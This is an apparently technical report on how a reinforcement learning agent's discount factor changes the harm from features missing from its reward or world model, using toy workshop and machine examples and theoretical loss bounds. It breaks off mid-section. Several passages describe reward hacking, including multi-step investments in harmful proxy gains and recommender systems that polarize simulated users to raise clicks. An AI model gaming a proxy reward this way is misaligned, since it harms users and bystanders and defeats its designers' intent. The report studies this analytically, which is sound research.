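# How an agent's planning horizon changes the harm done by features missing from its reward or its view of the world

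## What is a planning horizon, and in what ways can a feature be missing?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, which are programs or robots that act, observe what follows, and receive a numerical score. An agent's planning horizon is roughly how far into the future a score can be and still influence what the agent does now. The scoring rule and the agent's picture of its surroundings are both simplifications, and either can leave out something people care about. How much harm the omission does may depend on the planning horizon. Studying this precisely requires defining some terms, partly because researchers use "horizon" to mean several different things.

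### Rewards and discounting

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward, which is a number attached to each state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) illustrates side effects with a robot that has to push a box across a living room. The state is the position of the robot and the box, and the actions are pushes in various directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot loses 1 point for the time each push takes, and that the last push, which delivers the box, also earns 20. The straight route takes four pushes but crosses a rug, and going around the rug takes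 seven.

The agent needs a way to weigh a cost now against a gain later. The usual choice is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0, the robot counts only the 1-point cost of the first push, so it leaves the box alone. With γ = 0.5, the straight route is worth about 0.6 points, so it is barely worth starting. With γ = 0.9, the route is worth about 11.1 points. An agent with γ at or near 0 is called myopic, and one with γ near 1 is called far-sighted.

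A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). This sum, called the effective horizon, is a rough count of the steps that matter. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) write in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planners that search a tree of possible futures usually set their search depth to this number.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward ten steps away | Steps that hold 95% of the total weight |
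|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 299 |

The last column is a reminder that rewards beyond step 1/(1−γ) still count. With γ = 0.9, about a third of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. *AIXIjs* (2017) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) use a stricter measure, the ε-effective horizon, which is the number of steps needed to cover all but a share ε of the weight. For the discounting described here, it is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. With ε at 5%, it is roughly three times 1/(1−γ) when γ is close to 1. Either convention works as long as nobody treats it as a hard cutoff.

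Raising γ can change an agent's choice and then change it back. In a small example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent stands at a fork where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The discounted value of that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero when γ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5. The agent goes right for middling values of γ and left for very small and very large ones. A study that compares only two horizons could therefore miss a change of direction between them.

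The fork also shows why the discount used to choose actions has to stay separate from the discount used to judge the result. An agent that plans with γ = 0.5 values the right-hand branch at 12.5 points, but the same branch is worth about half a point when judged with γ = 0.99. Jiang and colleagues treat the evaluation discount as a fixed part of the problem and the planning discount as an adjustable setting of the algorithm. If the planning discount were also used for evaluation, a short-sighted agent would pass every test, because the test would also give little weight to later rewards.

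### Four meanings of "horizon"

So far "horizon" has meant how far the agent plans: how many steps of future reward enter the choice of the present action.

The optimization horizon is the number of steps of reward that the training procedure counts when it judges an action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes training that counts only the immediate reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of γ = 0 and an effective horizon of one step. A policy trained this way can still behave sensibly over long stretches, just as language models trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) can produce coherent paragraphs. Short-sighted training therefore removes one source of long-range planning, but the finished agent may still have learned to plan ahead from another source.

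The planning horizon is also different from how long the agent runs before someone stops or resets it. A thermostat that responds only to the present temperature has a planning horizon of one step but may run for twenty years. Harm can accumulate over those years even though the thermostat doesn't plan ahead.

Finally, task length often means the time a task takes a person. METR, which tests what AI models can do, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's "50%-time horizon" is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also uses this measure of difficulty. The measure is not how long a model spends on a task or how far ahead the model looks.

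These quantities often rise together, since long tasks tend to need long runs and some planning. But we need an argument before applying a finding about one of them to another.

Even "effective horizon" has a second meaning. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use it for a measure of how hard an environment is to learn. Their definition uses a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each one with random actions, repeats this m times, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return. If there are A possible actions, their effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. This definition doesn't describe how much an agent cares about the future. They set γ = 1 throughout, which makes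 the discount-based horizon, 1/(1−γ), infinite.

A task can have a long horizon by one notion and a short one by the other. Suppose every correct action earns a point, but all the points arrive at the end of the episode. An agent has no reason to act correctly unless it gives weight to rewards many steps away. Yet Laidlaw and colleagues' measure stays small however long the episode is, because random play is enough to reveal which first action is better. In this report, "effective horizon" always means 1/(1−γ).

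The amount of optimization, meaning how much training or search has gone into finding a good policy, is separate from the planning horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms for five million steps in each of 155 environments, whose episodes lasted from 10 to 200 steps. One of the algorithms, PPO, reached an optimal policy in 95 of the environments. More training at a fixed γ brings an agent closer to the best policy for that γ, while changing γ can change which policy is best. The two are easy to confuse in an experiment because, as Jiang and colleagues note, planning further ahead generally takes more computation. If a far-sighted agent does more harm than a short-sighted one, the reason may be that it weighs the future more or that more training or search went into its policy.

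### Unrewarded and unseen features

The box-pushing robot earns points for speed and delivery, but its owner also cares about the rug, which the box will dirty as it crosses. The true reward is what people want, and the proxy reward is the designer's imperfect stand-in for it. An unrewarded feature is one that matters to people but does not appear in the proxy reward, such as the cleanliness of the rug.

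An unseen feature affects present or future reward but is absent from the agent's representation or model of the world. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. On a real road, a street with an ambulance and a street without one look the same to the car, so it drives on when it should pull over. Treating different situations as the same is called state aliasing, and no amount of further practice in the simulator will fix it.

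Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a state a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that the state lumps together. A tester who sees a hundred good outcomes in a state therefore can't rule out a blind spot, because the next street may have an ambulance in it, and a single bad outcome is enough to prove that a blind spot exists.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, an earlier survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), makes the distinction between unrewarded and unseen features in different words. In one of its examples, a robot may observe the scratch it has left on a wall but have no information that scratches are bad. The scratch is seen but unrewarded, so a penalty for scratches would make a difference but better sensors would not.

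In their example of the opposite case, self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. The objective was sound, but the cars lacked the information that the birds move if a car edges forward, which engineers later added. The cars had detected the gulls, so "unseen" has to cover missing knowledge of consequences as well as missing objects.

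A feature can also be missing from both the reward and the agent's model. In the 2022 paper, the robot's model includes everything it needs to push the box quickly but nothing about what happens to the rug, and its reward doesn't account for dirt either. This may be the hardest combination to diagnose, because the robot can dirty the rug and still get a full score. The Boston cars' problem did show up in their scores, because they lost travel time, which was part of what they were supposed to save.

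It isn't always clear from an incident whether a feature is missing from the agent's reward, its view of the world, or both. If a car rewarded for short travel times speeds through a puddle and drenches a pedestrian, the splash is missing from its reward. The splash is also missing from its view of the world if the car's model doesn't include puddles and their effects. The right repair depends on which is the case. If the model can't tell a wet road from a dry one, a penalty alone would do little good, because it could only slow the car down on both.

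In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues give reasons to expect such gaps in almost any deployed system. Side effects are hard to foresee, systems are used in places that differ from where they were tested, and preferences vary between people and cultures. Robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale for some time before one in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. The researchers also identify a weakness in several proposed remedies that penalize an agent for changing its environment. These remedies depend on the agent's representation of the state, which in many cases includes only the features relevant to the assigned task, so the penalty doesn't cover changes to features the representation omits.

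This line of work established that agents with task-only states exist and do harm, but we can learn little from it about planning horizons. The methods in the 2022 paper deal with side effects that appear immediately after the action, so they hardly raise the question of how far ahead an agent would have to look to foresee them. Research on trained agents has focused more on gaps in the reward, and exploiting such a gap is called reward hacking.

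### Damage, and compared with what?

Damage here means true reward lost relative to a stated baseline, or V(baseline) − V(agent), where V is the sum of true rewards under the evaluation discount. The amount of damage depends heavily on the choice of baseline, as the box and rug examples show.

Suppose a dirty rug subtracts 8 points from the true reward, which we calculate without discounting. Going straight across the rug then yields 20 − 4 − 8 = 8 points, going around it yields 13, and leaving the box yields 0. A robot with γ = 0 leaves the box, while a robot with γ = 0.9 and no rug in its model or its reward goes straight across.

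Compared with the best available policy, the short-sighted robot does 13 points of harm and the far-sighted one does 5. Compared with doing nothing, the short-sighted robot does 0 and the far-sighted one does −8, meaning that it leaves its owner better off despite the dirty rug. The choice of baseline affects whether anyone would call the outcome harm, but it doesn't change the order of the two robots, because each comparison subtracts both scores from the same number.

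We can also compare each robot with a twin that has the same γ but takes the rug fully into account. The short-sighted twin also leaves the box, so the short-sighted robot loses nothing by missing the rug. The far-sighted twin goes around, so the far-sighted robot loses 5 points, which reverses the order we got by comparing with the best policy. Comparing a robot with its twin isolates the harm done by the gap, whereas comparing it with the best policy also counts the harm done by being short-sighted. The twin is therefore arguably the better baseline for studying how a gap's harm varies with the horizon, but studies don't usually report it. The "planning loss" of Jiang and colleagues, for example, compares the agent with the optimal policy, and takes the largest shortfall over all starting states instead of the average.

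Research on side effects often uses a state of the world as its baseline instead of a total reward, such as the state of the room before the robot started, or the state it would be in had the robot done nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues warned in the 2020 survey that such baselines ignore human preferences and may penalize every side effect, and that results are sensitive to the choice of baseline. Suppose the way around the rug took ten times as many pushes as the way across. The robot would then lose 40 points on the detour to earn 20, and the owner would do better to put up with the dirt. A robot that crossed the rug would have done no damage relative to the best policy, even though it would have spoiled the rug and moved a box relative to the room as it was that morning.

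## Why can the same gap harm a short-sighted and a far-sighted agent differently?

Leaving out the rug made the far-sighted robot lose 5 points but didn't harm the short-sighted robot, because the short-sighted robot never started the job. Other gaps harm short-sighted agents instead, and for some gaps no choice of γ helps.

An imaginary workshop with invented numbers shows all three patterns. The agent running it has a proxy reward, which is output. In each case, the agent uses its own γ to make one choice at the start and has to stick to it. We then judge the result with γ = 0.99, so that harm a hundred steps away still counts.

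### Case A: an investment with an uncounted harm

The agent can Work, which gives a proxy reward of 1 at every step, or Build a bigger workshop, which gives nothing for three steps and then 2 per step forever. Once it opens, the bigger workshop also pours waste into a river, which does 5 units of harm to the neighbors per step. The proxy reward doesn't include the waste.

The agent values Work at 1/(1−γ) and Build at 2γ³/(1−γ), because Build's rewards are twice as large but start three steps later. It therefore builds when 2γ³ is greater than 1, or when γ is above 0.794, which is an effective horizon above about 4.85 steps.

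The true reward from the bigger workshop is 2 − 5 = −3 per step. Judged with γ = 0.99, Work is worth 100 and Build is worth −3 × 0.99³/0.01, or about −291. A twin that counted the waste would not build at any γ. So the gap does no harm if the agent's γ is below the threshold, but lowers its true return by about 391 points if its γ is above it.

The damage appears in a single jump as the discount factor changes. Such jumps are normal when the numbers of states and actions are finite. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the range of discount factors then splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a similar jump in a simulated planning agent that could take a small reward at once or wait for a larger one. With γ at 0.4 or below,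 the agent always took the quick reward and collected 792 points. With γ at 0.6 or above, it collected 33,000. At 0.5, the two options were nearly tied and it wavered between them. That agent's reward had no gap in it, so waiting only helped. An experiment can miss the effect of the horizon if all the discount factors it tests are on the same side of the jump. In our workshop, for example, comparing γ = 0.9 with γ = 0.99 would show no effect.

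Building is an example of what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which the high return requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Researchers have also found such investments in simulated recommender systems, which choose what a person sees next and earn reward from clicks or other engagement. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a standard learning algorithm to recommend political content to simulated users. The reward counted clicks but not polarization, and the algorithm consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, which made their later clicks more reliable.

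Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with a myopic one. They scored each partly by how well its choices suited the preferences the simulated users would have had without its influence. The long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one. But the myopic recommender also pushed users' preferences toward one spot, and it did 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for such shifts. Our example assumes that work is harmless, but a real short-sighted alternative may do some harm too.

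### Case B: wear that later cuts output

Now the agent sets the speed of a machine. Running it fast yields a reward of 2 per step for three steps, after which the machine is worn out and yields nothing. Running it carefully yields 1.5 per step forever. The owner cares about the machine's condition, but the proxy reward depends only on output, so wear is an unrewarded feature. The agent's model includes wear.

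Fast is worth 2(1 + γ + γ²), which equals 2(1−γ³)/(1−γ), and Careful is worth 1.5/(1−γ). Careful is worth more when γ³ is greater than 1/4, or γ is above 0.63, which corresponds to an effective horizon above about 2.7 steps. With γ = 0.99, Fast is worth about 5.9 and Careful 150, even if the reward places no value on the machine itself.

An agent below the threshold wrecks the machine to gain half a point in each of the first three steps. An agent above the threshold looks after the machine without being rewarded for it, because its future output depends on the machine.

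Adding wear to the reward would help only the short-sighted agent. A penalty of just over half a point for each fast step would make even an agent with γ = 0 choose Careful. Without that penalty, the short-sighted agent loses about 144 points of output and the far-sighted agent loses nothing, the reverse of what happened with the river.

This protection covers only the agent's own losses, though. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant whose user ends the conversation if their accumulated satisfaction runs out. Suppose the user has 10 points of satisfaction left. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The moderate answer is better on average, adding 7 points compared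 with 4.5.

But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points that remain. If it plans for only one more round, it values the detailed answer at 9 points and the moderate one at 8, so it chooses the detailed answer, which is riskier. If it plans for more rounds, ending the conversation would also lose it later rewards, which gives it a reason to be cautious. But however far ahead it plans, it doesn't count any loss beyond the remaining 10 points, which the person bears.

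### Case C: the same wear, missing from the planner's model

The machine and its rewards stay the same, but now the planner's model doesn't include wear. In that model, Fast yields 2 per step forever, so the planner values Fast at 2/(1−γ) and Careful at 1.5/(1−γ). It therefore picks Fast at every γ.

The planner makes the same choice at γ = 0 and γ = 0.99, but its forecast is much worse at the higher value. It predicts 2 points and gets 2 at γ = 0, but predicts 200 and gets 5.9 at γ = 0.99.

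*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that when γ = 0, a policy's value doesn't depend on what the world does next, so a wrong model of what follows each action can't mislead the agent. The paper calls a model exploitable when one policy scores higher than another under that model but lower under the true one. For Fast and Careful, that happens only when γ is above 0.63. Below that, a twin that knew about the wear would also choose Fast, so the missing knowledge does no harm. Above it, the twin would switch to Careful, and the agent loses 144 points by not knowing about the wear. A longer planning horizon protected the machine in Case B, but it can't here because the agent doesn't know that the machine wears.

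Trial and error could still correct the mistake. Instead of calculating returns from a model, an agent can try each speed, add up the discounted rewards it receives, and choose the speed with the higher average. With γ = 0.99, it would record 5.9 for Fast and 150 for Careful, and it would switch to Careful without finding out about wear. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that planning inside a learned model lacks this built-in correction.

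The record of rewards has to cover at least five steps, because Careful doesn't overtake Fast until the fifth. An agent that ran four-step trials would still prefer Fast. The agent also has to use the whole record. Many learning methods instead estimate a choice's value as the immediate reward plus the estimated value of whatever the agent observes next. Suppose that after the first step the agent observes only that the machine is running, whichever speed it chose. The estimated value of that observation is the same for both speeds, so Fast comes out half a point ahead at every γ.

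*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) explains that the two estimates differ because the one-step method treats each observation as the full state, while averaging complete returns doesn't. The paper uses disagreement between the estimates as a sign that the agent's observations are missing something. It proves that the disagreement is zero when the agent observes the full state, and almost always nonzero in a broad class of problems where the agent doesn't.

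Each trial of Fast also wears out a machine. That is fine in a simulator, but not if what wears out can't be replaced.

Learning from complete returns doesn't protect the river in Case A, because the recorded rewards never include the waste. With γ = 0.99, the agent would record about 194 for Build and 100 for Work, so it would keep building. Similarly, the simulated recommender had records of clicks but not of the opinions behind them, and it still learned to increase its reward by changing those opinions. Experience can make up for a feature the agent can't see, but the agent uses what it learns to increase the proxy reward.

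### The range between the two thresholds

Suppose one agent faces both the building choice of Case A and the speed choice of Case B, with the same γ for both.

| Planning γ | Effective horizon | Choices | Total true value, judged with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.63 | Below 2.7 | Work, Fast | 106 |
| 0.63 to 0.794 | 2.7 to 4.85 | Work, Careful | 250 |
| Above 0.794 | Above 4.85 | Build, Careful | −141 |

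The agent does well only between the two thresholds, where it looks far enough ahead to protect the machine but not far enough to invest in the harmful workshop. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar safe middle range in a gridworld experiment. The far-sighted agent comes last in the table only because the waste is so harmful. If the waste harmed the neighbors by 2 per step instead of 5, the far-sighted agent would score 150 and the short-sighted one would come last.

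Economists have found the same two opposing effects in the use of natural resources. They measure impatience with a discount rate, and a high rate corresponds to a low γ. Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, explains that a higher rate lowers the value of what is left in the ground, which encourages extraction, much as impatience leads an agent to wear out the machine. But a higher rate also raises the cost of the investment that extraction requires. Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that a higher rate doesn't always deplete a resource faster, contrary to the conventional view, and that the effect depends partly on how much capital extraction needs.

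Bulte and van Soest (1996), in *A Note on High Discount Rates and Depletion of Primary Forests*, modeled a logging firm and found that untouched forest lasts longest at a moderate discount rate. A very impatient firm cuts it early for the money, and a very patient firm does so because logged forest grows back and yields more timber later. In their model the firm has to clear all the forest by a fixed date, so the discount rate affects only how quickly the untouched forest disappears.

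An intermediate horizon can also be best when the reward is wrong because data are scarce, rather than because a designer left out a feature. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that infer a reward from an expert's behavior. When there is little data, an intermediate discount factor gives the policy most like the expert's, because errors in the inferred reward favor a shorter horizon while the need to match the expert's own horizon favors a longer one.

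### What decides the direction of the effect

Whether a longer horizon makes a gap more or less harmful depends on four things, and we can see each by changing the workshop.

The difference depends partly on whether exploiting the gap requires an investment. If the bigger workshop took ten steps to build instead of three, the agent would build it only if γ were above 0.933, an effective horizon of about 15 steps. If the workshop opened at once, even an agent with γ = 0 would build it. Short-sightedness therefore does not prevent harmful actions that are rewarded immediately, such as a chatbot flattering its user.

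The timing of the harm also matters, because a horizon long enough for one kind of wear may be far too short for another. If the machine could run fast for ten steps before it wore out, the agent would need γ above 0.871 to choose Careful. If the machine lasted fifty steps, the agent would need γ above 0.973, an effective horizon of about 37 steps.

Timing can also remove the safe middle range. With the ten-step machine and the original three-step building time, the threshold for Careful (0.871) is higher than the threshold for Build (0.794). An agent between the two thresholds builds the harmful workshop and also wears out the machine. Its total is about −272, which is worse than both the short-sighted agent's 119 and the far-sighted agent's −141. With the payoffs used here, a safe range exists only if the machine's life at full speed is less than twice the building time. Without knowing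 these delays, we can't assume that a moderate horizon is a safe compromise.

The agent's model matters because planning further ahead helps prevent only the harm the agent can foresee. The wear in Case C shows how missing knowledge can make a long horizon ineffective, but missing knowledge can also prevent harm. If a planner didn't know that the bigger workshop would raise output, it would have no reason to build it, however far ahead it planned.

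The last condition is whether the harm feeds back into the proxy reward. Suppose the neighbors get the bigger workshop shut down after twenty steps of operation, and the agent then earns nothing. Then Build beats Work only when γ is between about 0.80 and 0.96. A more short-sighted agent chooses Work because it won't wait for the workshop to open, and a more far-sighted one does so because it gives enough weight to the income it would lose after the closure. As at the fork described earlier, the agent's choice changes and then changes back as γ rises. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) shows that this can happen even with a policy that is best at every γ close enough to 1, as Work is here.

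## How fast does the loss from an unseen feature grow with the horizon?

The planner in Case C had no information about wear, and above the threshold it lost 144 points as a result. In many cases the gap is less complete, and an agent may have some evidence about what it can't see and be only slightly wrong about it. Theorists have proved limits on how much loss a slight error can cause at a given horizon, and have also built problems in which a slight error causes a very large loss when the horizon is long.

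### From a small error in belief to a large loss

Consider a mild case of state aliasing, in which a machine is either sound or worn and the agent can't inspect it directly. With a complete log of past readings, the agent would put the chance of wear at 10%. If it keeps only the latest reading, it can't tell this log from others that end with the same reading, so its estimate is the average over all of them, 10.5%.

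A belief state lists the probability of each hidden state, given what the agent has observed. In *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) measure the error by adding up the absolute differences between two such lists. In the example, the beliefs differ by 0.005 for "worn" and 0.005 for "sound", so the error is 0.01. They call a summary of the past ε-sufficient if this error is at most ε for every history.

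Their theorem assumes that the agent has unlimited data and plans perfectly with the model it builds from its summaries. If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, the agent loses at most

2εR_max / (1−γ)³

compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. More data of the same kind wouldn't reduce this loss, because it comes entirely from the discarded information.

Following an error through the proof shows where the three factors of 1/(1−γ) come from. Let γ = 0.8 (an effective horizon of 5 steps), ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1.

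The first factor converts an error in belief into an error in value. Two histories with the same summary can each differ from it by ε in opposite directions. At worst, this amounts to moving a probability of 0.01 from one hidden state to another. The best hidden state can be worth at most 5 points more than the worst, since a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 5. So an action's value can differ by at most 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 between the two histories.

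The other two factors come from a lemma in Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman's *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) about merging states with similar values. The agent's model averages over the histories it has merged, which can put a value off by 0.05. The model estimates the next state's value the same way, which can add another 0.05, discounted by 0.8, and so on for every later step. These errors sum to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25.

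That is the error in the value of one action. The agent could overrate a bad action by 0.25 and underrate a good one by 0.25, and so choose an action that is worse by 0.5, which is where the 2 in the formula comes from. It could then make a mistake of the same size at every later step, for a total loss of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, half of the 5 available.

The table repeats the calculation for other horizons, again with ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1.

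| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Limit on the loss | Largest possible total reward | Limit as a share of that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.16 | 2 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 200% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 | 100 | 20,000% |

Once the effective horizon passes 1/√(2ε), the limit is larger than the largest possible total, which is the most an agent can lose, so it stops being informative. This happens at about 7 steps for ε = 0.01. Cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, only extends this to about 71 steps.

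The limit on the loss grows with the cube of the effective horizon, but one of the three factors is there because a longer horizon has more reward to lose. As a share of the largest possible total reward, the limit grows with the square of the effective horizon.

The number of factors also depends on what ε measures, so we have to check that before comparing the exponents in two such results. Abel and colleagues' lemma has two factors because its ε is already an error in value. When they instead merge states with similar rewards and similar transitions, ε is a one-step error, and converting it to an error in value adds a third factor.

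The theorem also uses the same γ for planning and for evaluation, so moving down the table both makes the agent plan further ahead and gives later losses more weight. The theorem doesn't cover comparisons like those in the workshop, where only the planning discount changed, so it doesn't show whether a particular agent would do less harm with a shorter planning horizon.

### How large the loss is in practice

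An upper bound allows for a large loss but doesn't show that one occurs. An error in belief causes a loss only if it changes a choice. If the agent would service the machine at a 10% chance of wear and also at 10.5%, discarding the log doesn't change that decision at any horizon.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an exact formula for the loss in tasks that either succeed or fail at the end. It compares an agent that acts on the full history with one that acts on a compressed version. The difference in their success rates is a sum with one term for each step. Each term is the average drop in the chance of success when the compressed agent chooses that action and the full-history agent chooses all the later ones. If compression lowers the chance of success by one percentage point at each of 20 steps, the success rate falls by 20 points. If it does so at only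 one step, the rate falls by one point, even if the task is long. The loss depends on how many decisions need the missing information, and that number need not rise with the length of the task.

*The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss that is proportional to the length of the task. In one specially constructed problem, the actual loss was half the limit. But the limit is uninformative for Tiger, a standard test problem, because Tiger's rewards are so large.

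Abel and colleagues tested their lemma in five small simulated tasks with γ fixed at 0.95. They merged more states by raising ε, the permitted difference in value. At this γ, their limit on the loss exceeds the largest possible total reward once ε rises above 0.025. In two of the tasks, a chain of states and a minefield, merging states left the policy as good as before or very nearly so. In a task where a taxi has to deliver passengers, performance held steady until ε was a little above 0.02 and then collapsed. The researchers explain that the taxi earns nothing unless it completes the job, so it loses all the reward if it lacks one essential piece of information. Performance declined smoothly in randomly generated problems, where many policies are nearly optimal. These experiments show that the loss depends heavily on the structure of the task, but they don't show the effect of the horizon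 because γ never changed.

François-Lavet and colleagues varied the discount factor. Their main experiment used 50 randomly generated problems, each with five hidden states, two actions and five possible observations. The observation matched the hidden state only half the time. The agent learned from recordings of 2 to 5,000 runs, each with 100 random actions. Its policy could depend on the current observation alone, or also on the previous one or two observations and actions.

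The longer histories gave better policies when data were plentiful, as the theorem would suggest, but the shortest history did best when there were only a few runs. Longer histories give the agent many more situations to learn about. There are 5 possible summaries with the current observation alone, 50 with one earlier step and 500 with two, so the same recordings provide far fewer examples of each. The researchers proved a separate limit on the loss from scarce data. This limit rises with the number of summaries and with the square of the effective horizon. Adding a missing feature can therefore make a policy worse if there are too few data to learn how to use it.

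The same trade-off appeared in a simulated household power system with solar panels, a battery and hydrogen storage. Each hour, the agent decided whether to make hydrogen, use it or do neither. It couldn't observe the season or the weather directly, but past consumption and solar output gave some information about both. A longer history of these readings helped the agent when the training data were varied and hurt it when they were not.

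The researchers tested the discount factor on 10 random problems with eight hidden states and eight observations, and gave every agent the same three-step history. They changed only the discount used in training and judged every policy by its total undiscounted reward over 100 steps. A low training discount worked better with little data, and a high one with a lot. But they call the discount's influence "more subtle" than that of the state representation.

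This is some evidence against the steep growth in the table, and the evaluation horizon was properly fixed. But it isn't a direct test of whether discarded information does more harm at a longer planning horizon. That would require varying the history length and the discount together, and this experiment kept the history at three steps. François-Lavet and colleagues also call both of their theoretical limits loose and recommend choosing the representation by testing policies on held-out data.

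### When learning needs exponentially more data

A lower bound shows that, on at least one problem, no algorithm can do better than a certain amount. The best-known lower bounds concern agents that describe each situation and action with a list of d numbers, called features. The agent estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of its features and has to learn the weights.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked what happens when a weighted sum is nearly but not exactly right. Their hard case is a tree. At each of H levels the agent goes left or right, and exactly one state at the last level gives a reward of 1, while the others give 0. A tree with 20 levels has 524,288 final states, and each further level doubles the number. The agent knows the whole tree but not which final state gives the reward.

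The features that Du and colleagues construct don't help the agent find the winning state, even though a weighted sum of them gives nearly the right value everywhere. Each state gets a random direction in a space of d dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular to one another. Weights that point in the winning state's direction therefore give that state a value of about 1 and every other state about 0. The same features would work equally well if any other state were the winner, so they don't indicate where to look, and the agent has to search the last level more or less one state at a time.

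They prove that once the error in the values reaches about √(H/d), finding a policy within half a point of the best one can take a number of runs exponential in H. They add that the result also holds for discounted problems if 1/(1−γ) replaces H.

The harm here differs from the loss in François-Lavet and colleagues' theorem because it would disappear with unlimited data. An agent given the right weights would walk straight to the reward. But with imperfect features, finding those weights takes a very large amount of data, and that amount grows with the horizon.

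Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Du and colleagues say that almost any random choice of features produces their hard case. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reply that the example amounts to finding a needle in a haystack, and that its features are uninformative even though they approximate the rewards accurately in a certain sense.

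*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) shows that an agent that accepts a larger loss can learn from an amount of data that grows only as a fixed power of the effective horizon. The result assumes that d features approximate the value of every policy to within ε, and that the agent has a simulator it can start from any state. The learned policy's loss is then of order ε√d/(1−γ)², with the same two factors of 1/(1−γ) as Abel and colleagues' lemma. This is consistent with the tree, where the features are so inaccurate that ε√d alone is already as large as all the available reward.

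The exponential growth is real, but it depends on features that carry almost no information about where the reward is. Designers usually choose features, or train networks to produce them, because they help locate the reward. The tree is a better model of a task with a single distant reward and no signs of progress along the way.

Exact features don't always remove the problem, however. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves that learning can take exponentially many samples even when a weighted sum of the features gives the optimal values exactly and the best action is better than the others by a constant margin. In that case, a simulator that can start from any state removes the need for exponentially many samples, so the difficulty comes partly from how the agent can collect data, as well as from what it can represent.

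### When errors multiply at each step

In the proof of the upper bound, each step adds an error of about the same size, so the total grows as a power of the horizon. Some learning methods instead multiply the error at each step, so it can become too large even over a short horizon.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, constructed an example in offline learning, where the agent must estimate how good a given policy is using only a fixed set of recordings. The features can represent the value of every policy exactly, and the recordings cover every feature equally well. Even so, the agent needs at least on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of features and H is the horizon.

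When d = 8, each level of the problem has four ordinary states, which appear in the recordings, and a fifth, which never does. The fifth state's features are half the sum of the other four states' features, so a weighted sum of features gives it twice their average value. If the agent overestimates the value of each ordinary state by 0.01, it overestimates the fifth by 0.02.

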